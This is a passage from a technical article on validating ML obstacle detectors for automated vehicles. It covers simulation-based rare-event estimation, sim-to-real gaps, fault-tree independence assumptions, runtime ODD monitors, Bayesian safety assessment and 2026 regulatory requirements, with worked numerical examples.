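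*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) found a similar gap in robot navigation. Simulation identified about two thirds of the disturbances that made the physical robot fail and missed 28. The paper concludes that a disturbance can be unsafe even if it causes no failure in simulation.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) compares how vehicle detectors perform on real and rendered images of the same streets. The researchers rebuilt recorded scenes in a driving simulator, then used a diffusion model to make the rendered images look more like photographs. They ran three detectors trained on real images and calculated each one's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses vehicles or reports ones that aren't there.

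| Detector | Real images | Rendered images | Rendered images made more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors kept roughly half of their score on real images when tested on the rendered images, and 59% to 69% on the more realistic ones. Some of the loss came from position errors in the rebuilt vehicles, whose corners were off by 0.57 metres on average. PETR was the best detector on real images by seven points, but DETR3D was the best on the more realistic renderings, so a developer using this simulator to choose between them would pick the wrong one.

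The lower scores suggest that this simulator produces many spurious failures, which would make p_sim too high. But an average does not show the number of hidden failures, which are vehicles that a detector found in the rendered image but missed in the real one.

Studies of simulators often leave open whether simulated failures match real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies, 76% of which try to reduce the differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as the quality of sensor data together with the car's behaviour. The reviewers point out that a smaller difference does not by itself establish that simulated and real tests pass and fail in the same cases.

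### Real tests aimed at simulated failures

Testers can also try to reproduce simulated failures in the real world. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports a trial with small drones in which four of six simulated failures happened again in flight. In one of them, the pilot had to take over to save the drone. The development team had found only one of the failures in 18 months of ordinary testing. The two that did not recur both involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that limits where the drone may fly. The real geofence worked correctly, so the fault was probably in the simulated one.

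Such tests measure s. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen simulated failures also occur on the road, about 30% of p_sim is spurious, and the real failure probability is at least about 0.7 × 10⁻⁶. These tests cannot provide the upper bound that a safety claim needs, because hidden failures occur only under conditions where the simulated test passes.

The tester could instead aim real tests at conditions where the detector only just passed, with a score near zero. Suppose these conditions make up 1% of the profile. If 3,000 random real tests within that 1% produce no misses, hidden failures there have a probability below 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵. These tests don't reduce the uncertainty about the other 99%, which includes failures without warning, such as the wet-road reflection.

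To rule those out, the tester would have to argue from the physics that the simulator cannot be badly wrong there. Zhao and colleagues propose, as future work, a Bayesian argument that combines the test results with evidence about the physical models and the quality of the software. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, consider it unclear whether anyone can build a sufficiently accurate simulator and justify the claim that it is equivalent to the real world.

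Subset simulation makes this argument harder because it concentrates its tests in extreme conditions, where engineers usually have the least real data. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to choose where to test a real car, then compared the real and simulated cars under matched conditions. The simulated car reached a sideways acceleration of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt, apparently because the simulated suspension was too stiff. Geometric measurements of the manoeuvre agreed much better. A performance function based on sideways acceleration would have led the search towards a fault in the simulator.

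### Combining many simulated tests with a few real ones

Some methods use a small number of paired tests to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate how well a robot arm picks up and places objects:

real average ≈ average of the simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the paired tests

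The correction removes the simulator's bias, even if the simulator is poor. With 60 paired tests and 700 additional simulated ones, the confidence interval was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real tests alone. Simulation reduced the number of real tests needed for that width by about a quarter. More simulation cannot make the interval narrower than the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on the paired tests. In one experiment, the simulated and real results were almost uncorrelated, and simulation did not reduce the number of real tests needed.

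Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, also scale the simulated results according to how well they predict the real ones. With n paired tests and k additional simulated ones, this multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ² k/(k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. In one trial they measured the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections. The correlation was above 0.9, and 138 real drives with 781 simulated ones gave as much information as 807 real drives. For a walking robot with a correlation of 0.07, the variance fell by only 0.3%.

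The same formula gives less encouraging results for rare misses. Suppose the detector's failure probability is 10⁻⁵ both in simulation and on the road, and the simulator reproduces 90% of the real misses. Then ρ is about 0.9, and unlimited simulation reduces the variance by 81%. Measuring p to within 10% would take 1.9 million real tests instead of ten million, or 7.5 million if the simulator reproduced only half of the real misses. Luo and colleagues say their method covers average performance and that they have not yet extended it to rare, severe outcomes. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) also estimates an average.

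Unlike with a whole driving system, developers can collect real tests of a detector without staging them. They can run it in shadow mode, where it operates in real cars without influencing the driving. A thousand cars that each meet ten obstacles an hour would meet 3 million in 300 hours. But it is hard to tell when the detector has missed one. A lidar could check the detector, but fog that hides an obstacle from the camera may also hide it from the lidar.

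### Conditions missing from the list

p_sim leaves out every failure caused by a condition that the simulation omits. Suppose p_sim is 10⁻⁶ and the simulated road is always dry, but real roads in the ODD are wet 10% of the time and the detector misses one obstacle in 10,000 on wet roads. Wet roads then add 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, which is ten times p_sim.

Digital twins of real places can also have large omissions. The twins of two roadside sites in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) contained no walking pedestrians, and their objects were smaller and had fewer lidar points than real ones. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, participants named lighting, shadows and reflections among the effects that are hard to simulate.

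Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, replace the detector in the simulator with a perception error model, so they don't have to render images that might be unrealistic. This small neural network predicts how likely the real detector is to find an obstacle, given its type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. They trained it on a detector's results for 37,498 obstacles in real photographs. Using the model in a simulated car that has to brake behind another, they estimated a crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

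Innes and Ramamoorthy admit that time of day, weather and road reflections also affect detection and are missing from the model. These omissions matter most when a crash requires many misses in a row, because the simulation draws the result for each image separately. On a real road, glare that hides an obstacle in one image usually hides it in the next as well. To show why random testing is hopeless, they consider a detector that finds an obstacle in 99% of images and causes a crash only if it misses 20 in a row. They calculate a crash probability of 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which assumes that the misses are independent.

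Vaicenavicius and colleagues make no assumption about how errors in successive images are related. They use the worst case, in which the detector misses the obstacle either in every image or in none. The crash probability is then at most the lowest miss probability of any single image, here 10⁻². The true value is probably between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻², depending largely on lasting conditions such as glare, which the model leaves out.

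### After retraining

The tester needs an estimate for the detector as it runs in the car. *In the Driver's Seat* reports an engineer's warning that a network may behave differently after developers convert and optimise it for the vehicle's computer. The tester should therefore run the converted network in the simulator.

When developers retrain the detector, its failure probability changes in two ways:

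p_new = p_old + P(old version passes, new version fails) − P(old version fails, new version passes)

Running the new version on the 317 old failures is quick but measures only the last term. If 285 of them now pass, retraining has fixed about 90% of the old failures. Any new failures are in conditions that the old version handled correctly, so the tester needs a complete new run that starts with random tests. In simulation this takes only a few thousand tests. To simplify their model of testing and repair, Zhao and colleagues assume that a fix removes a failure region and creates no new ones. That assumption is hard to defend for a neural network.

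Some real-world evidence remains usable after a detector is retrained. Developers can run the new detector on old recordings that they did not use for training, because the footage does not depend on the detector's output. Test drives of a whole car cannot be reused in the same way, because a car that brakes earlier gets into different situations. Vaicenavicius and colleagues say that changing most modules of a self-driving car in principle means validating the car again from scratch, which is one reason they prefer to analyse components separately. In their example, a car meets fewer than one stationary object per 100 km and fails to detect fewer than one in 1,000 of them, so it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. Retraining the detector would require new evidence only for the rate of missed objects.

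Luo and colleagues suggest that their method can use results from an earlier version of the component instead of simulated results. This works if the two versions tend to fail under the same conditions. Developers who retrain a detector on its old failures are trying to remove that overlap, so the old results are least useful when the retraining succeeds.

Repeated retraining on simulated failures also makes the simulated estimate less reliable. Suppose the detector's first version has a simulated failure probability of 10⁻⁵, with no spurious failures, and hidden failures add 10⁻⁶. Its real failure probability is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, 10% above the simulated one. If retraining removes 99% of the simulated failures but none of the hidden ones, the simulated probability falls to 10⁻⁷ and the real one to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The detector now fails a tenth as often, but its real failure probability is 11 times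 the simulated estimate.

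## Using the estimate in a safety argument

To show that a car is safe, its maker needs a collision rate, but subset simulation gives the probability that the obstacle detector misses an obstacle. Converting that probability into a collision rate takes only a few multiplications, but most of them assume that failures are independent.

### From missed frames to crashes

For the detector that misses 1% of frames and causes a crash only after 20 misses in a row, the crash probability lies between 10⁻⁴⁰ (independent misses) and 10⁻² (misses that always come together). A simple model covers the range in between. Let a share c of the misses come from something that lasts for all 20 frames, such as glare, and let the rest occur at random. Then

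P(20 misses in a row) ≈ 0.01 c + 0.01²⁰

The second term is negligible unless c is very close to zero. If one miss in 100 is lasting, the crash probability is 10⁻⁴. To claim 10⁻⁷, the car maker would have to show that fewer than one miss in 100,000 is lasting. The error rate per frame is therefore a poor predictor of the crash risk.

The obstacle detector's test avoids this multiplication because it covers a whole second. Subset simulation then directly estimates the probability that the detector misses the obstacle in all 20 frames, provided that simulated glare and fog last as long as real glare and fog.

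Similar care is needed when a radar backs up the camera. If the detector misses one obstacle in 100,000 and the radar misses 1% of all obstacles, multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁷. But the radar may do worse than usual on obstacles the camera misses. If the simulator has a good radar model, the tester can run the radar on the failing tests from the final round. If the radar misses 10% of those, the joint probability is 10⁻⁶.

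To test the whole system rather than the component alone, Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a car with a perception error model in place of its detector. The car follows 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h. When the car in front stops abruptly, the following car brakes once the model reports an obstacle within 10 metres. Each run lasts 100 time steps, and a gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash.

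None of 10,000 ordinary runs crashed, so the researchers used the cross-entropy method to train a small network that makes misses more likely at the distances where they are dangerous. After ten rounds of training with 100 runs each, 52 of the next 100 runs crashed, and weighting them gave the estimate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Runs with three different scores gave estimates between 2 and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

They also tried a cruder proposal with a 50% chance of a miss at each step. It produced 748 crashes in 1,000 runs, but its estimate was about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, with a standard error of roughly half that. The two estimates differ by 29 orders of magnitude, so neither a large number of crashes nor a moderate standard error shows that an estimate is right.

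The better estimate also has no reference value, and it depends on an error model that leaves out lasting conditions such as glare. Given one obstacle that the real detector found and one it missed, the error model ranks them correctly only about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a miss rate of 1%, an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ corresponds to about seven independent misses in a row, so the true figure would be far higher if even a small share of misses were lasting.

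### From an acceptable risk to a target for the component

Safety engineers usually work in the other direction, starting from the risk they can accept. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Under aviation guidance, a failure with minor consequences is acceptable about once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree gives the sign detector a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, which Pai halves because an aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average.

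The detector examines 12 images of a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them. The system therefore fails if there are seven or more misses. If the detector misses the sign in each image independently with probability q, then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at q = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵.

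Under the formula, a system that may miss one sign in 5,000 can use a detector that misses the sign in one image out of ten. But successive images of the same sign resemble one another, as Pai acknowledges. If the misses always came together, this detector would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Pai replies that the formula only sets requirements and that developers must verify the system on realistic image sequences. This is fair, but it means the safety claim depends on the test with whole sequences. By the 3/n rule, that test takes about 15,000 approaches without a failure. Checking the rate per image takes about 26,000 independent images by Pai's calculation and would not show how often the system misses a sign.

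A single target for the whole ODD also allows all the failures to occur in one condition. In *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) break an acceptable risk down into targets for the learned components of a perception system. They then split each component's inputs into areas using a very finely divided ODD, which they call a μODD. Testing every area fully is not feasible, so they test more where the risk is higher.

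For the obstacle detector, a car maker might allocate 2 × 10⁻⁶ of a total allowed miss probability of 10⁻⁵ to thick fog, which makes up 1% of the profile. The detector may then miss at most one obstacle in 5,000 in thick fog. Supporting that limit takes 15,000 thick-fog tests without a miss, but 300,000 random tests from the whole profile would include only about 3,000 in thick fog.

### From failures per demand to failures per hour

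Safety limits are often rates per hour, while the detector's failure probability p applies to each demand, meaning each obstacle it has to report. The demand rate λ, the number of demands per hour, connects the two:

failures per hour = λ × p

In the formula, p is an average over obstacles, not over hours of driving. For example, a car might spend half its time on motorways, where it meets two obstacles an hour and p = 10⁻⁶, and half in towns, where it meets 18 an hour and p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Averaging over hours gives 6 × 10⁻⁶, but nine tenths of the obstacles are in towns, so the correct figure is 10⁻⁵. Weather records and traffic statistics usually describe hours, so a tester who builds the profile from them has to reweight it by the number of obstacles per hour.

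*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) makes this conversion for driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. It adopts a limit of 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour and assumes two demands a day. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train has three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. The table assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that all misses are independent.

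| | Misses per demand | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Limit | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

(For one module, the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which does not match its own inputs.)

Three modules appear to beat the limit by a factor of about 300, but the system exceeds the limit if the other two modules also miss more than about one in 1,300 of the obstacles that a single module misses. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to recognise fog or snow and stop the train. For other causes of joint misses, they propose to record which pixels each channel relied on and to test statistically whether the two sets of pixels are independent. Such a test gives weak evidence about joint misses, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark object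 at night. Checking the limit directly would require testing 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss.

### Time outside the ODD

The estimate of p covers only conditions inside the ODD. If a share e of all demands occurs outside it without anyone noticing, the overall failure probability is

p_total = (1 − e) p_in + e p_out

If e = 0.1% and the failure probability outside the ODD is 1%, the second term is 10⁻⁵. A detector with p_in = 10⁻⁶ then fails 11 times as often as estimated, and improving it inside the ODD hardly reduces its overall failure probability.

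A runtime monitor checks during the drive whether conditions are still inside the ODD, so that the car can slow down, stop or hand over to a driver when they are not. If the monitor detects nine exits in ten, e falls to 0.01% and the second term to 10⁻⁶. This assumes that the exits it misses are no more dangerous than the ones it detects. A monitor that measures fog with the detector's own camera may miss exactly the fog in which the detector fails. If the detector's failure probability were 10% in the missed exits, those exits alone would contribute 10⁻⁵, and the monitor would not have reduced the second term at all.

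The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise warns that a monitor with a learned part makes errors of its own. A car can use satellite positioning to determine whether it is on a motorway, but it may need computer vision to recognise fog or rain. New kinds of object are even harder to recognise, because a network learns only the features needed for its training task and may not detect what is new about them.

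Some monitors estimate how far to trust the component at each moment instead of giving a yes or no. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed one for the object detector in a self-parking car. It feeds live readings of light, rain, fog and speed into a Bayesian network, which returns a confidence score and its variance. They also used an algorithm to learn the limits of the ODD from simulated drives. Under one learned rule, driving above about 57 km/h in heavy rain is inside the ODD only when visibility is below 2.6 km. This looks backwards, and the algorithm may have fitted chance patterns in the data, so engineers should review learned limits before a monitor uses them.

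A monitor's records are also useful for checking the operational profile and, if necessary, reweighting the estimate.

### What testing alone can support

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates required of the most critical software. One of them, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayes' theorem. If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the system then runs for t hours without a failure, the probability that it survives another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another 1,000 is only 50%. An assessor would need to see about a billion failure-free hours, or 114,000 years, to put the probability of failure in the next hour at 10⁻⁹.

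Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected the popular workaround of running several separately written versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities, because no feasible experiment can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure probabilities of the freight train's three modules.

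Subset simulation does not refute these arguments. It needs few tests because it chooses the conditions of each one, which is possible in a simulator but not in ordinary traffic. The safety argument then needs the evidence that the 1993 papers found missing, but for the simulator instead.

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation assumes no prior evidence, so an assessor who has good prior evidence needs fewer tests. Conservative Bayesian inference uses such evidence without requiring a complete prior distribution. Popov (2025) explains in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that the assessor supplies only a few numbers, such as their confidence that the failure probability is below some target. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with those numbers.

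For the obstacle detector, design reviews and simulation might make an assessor 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁶. If the limit is 10⁻⁵, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁶ and 10% just above 10⁻⁵. After n real tests without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets the limit is

0.9 e^(−n/10⁶) / (0.9 e^(−n/10⁶) + 0.1 e^(−n/10⁵))

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after 83,000 tests, compared with 300,000 without prior evidence. If the assessor starts with 50% confidence instead, reaching 95% takes 327,000 tests. The reduction therefore comes entirely from the initial 90%, which the assessor has to justify.

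Popov objects that such calculations ignore the conditions of each test. In an invented example, five cars drive a total of 500 miles in five kinds of conditions without an accident. A calculation that ignores the conditions becomes more optimistic after the drive. Popov's model treats each condition separately, and with his inputs its mean accident probability per mile rises from 0.0023 to 0.0025. The lack of accidents lowers the estimate for every condition, but the drive also raises the expected share of the most dangerous condition from 10% to 23%. The confidence that the accident probability is below 0.001 is 2.8% with the conservative method and 2.3% with Popov's model, so the conservative method is not always more cautious.

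The rise depends on treating the test drive as a sample of future driving. Developers often send test cars to difficult places on purpose, so those miles are little evidence of where customers will drive. If the original shares were kept, the same 500 miles would lower the mean to 0.0020. Popov's model also assumes that a good record in one condition is no evidence about the others, which he admits may be hard to justify. Still, the example shows why an assessor needs to know the conditions of each test as well as the number of tests.

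### What the rules require in late 2026

Unlike the European rules for automatic landing, with their probability limits, the newer rules for learned components mostly require an argument with evidence.

Pai explains that the established guidelines for aviation software rely by design on a rigorous development process rather than on failure probabilities. EASA is extending this approach to learned components under the name "learning assurance". *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes learning assurance as the work that gives sufficient confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers must define an ODD for the learned component itself, in finer detail than the operating conditions of the whole system. EASA sets objectives but does not prescribe the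 methods for meeting them, so a developer can offer a rare-event estimate as evidence but does not have to.

Much of this is still in draft. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems, and they expected an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, later that year. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI and the proposed third issue of its guidance, from June 2026.

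According to the same paper, if an organisation relies on the output of an AI-based tool in safety work without checking it independently, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This principle could apply to the test method itself if a tester uses a learned score or a surrogate model to estimate p.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, including how to build an assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full ISO standard, and its use is voluntary.

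The United Nations has prepared a regulation for approving automated vehicles and a parallel global technical regulation. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the technical regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, instead of a single performance limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the technical regulation's other requirements, which include a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted both texts said in March 2026 that they depend more on such evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

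The UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for the new rules on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation for approving vehicles is not yet in force. The UN sent it to the participating countries on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

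A manufacturer can include an estimate from subset simulation in a safety case, but has to defend the profile, the simulator and the run used to produce it. None of these accounts of the UN rules mentions a required failure probability for a learned component.

### A model claim

A claim about the obstacle detector could read as follows, with invented figures:

> In simulator version 3, detector version 7 misses an obstacle with an estimated probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Ten independent runs of subset simulation give a 95% interval from 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. A miss means that the detector reports the obstacle in none of 20 frames during one second. The estimate assumes operational profile version 2, which describes the obstacles that cars meet in daylight in Germany, inside the stated ODD. The detector also passed 300,000 random tests in the same simulator without a miss. On the road, the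 same version ran on the car's own computer and missed none of the 30,000 obstacles it met in a random sample of driving inside the ODD. Its real probability of a miss inside the ODD is therefore below 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. The claim expires if developers change the detector or the camera, or if monitoring shows that any condition is more than twice as common as in the profile.

The claim lists the simulated and real figures separately because they support different conclusions. An engineer who needs an upper bound for a fault tree should use 10⁻⁴ and add a separate term for time outside the ODD. If the fault tree requires 10⁻⁵, the road tests alone are not enough. An assessor who accepts the simulation as grounds for 90% prior confidence in 10⁻⁶ could claim 10⁻⁵, but only with 92% confidence.

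EASA suggests that authorities ask how the evidence connects to the safety assessment and which parts need independent review. For a rare-event estimate, an assessor can be more specific:

- Does the car's software use the same definition of a miss as the test?
- Which frequencies in the operational profile come from records, and which from expert judgement?
- Does the profile describe obstacles or hours of driving?
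- Did the tester run the exact version that customers will receive?
- How far apart were the separate runs, and did a different score give a similar estimate?
- How many random tests did the tester add, and did the search find planted failures?
- How did the tester choose the real tests, and how would anyone know if the detector had missed an obstacle?
- Which multiplications in the fault tree assume independence, and has anyone measured joint failures?
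- How often does the car leave its ODD, and what share of those exits does the monitor overlook?
- Who checks whether the claim has expired, and who can take the detector out of service if it has?
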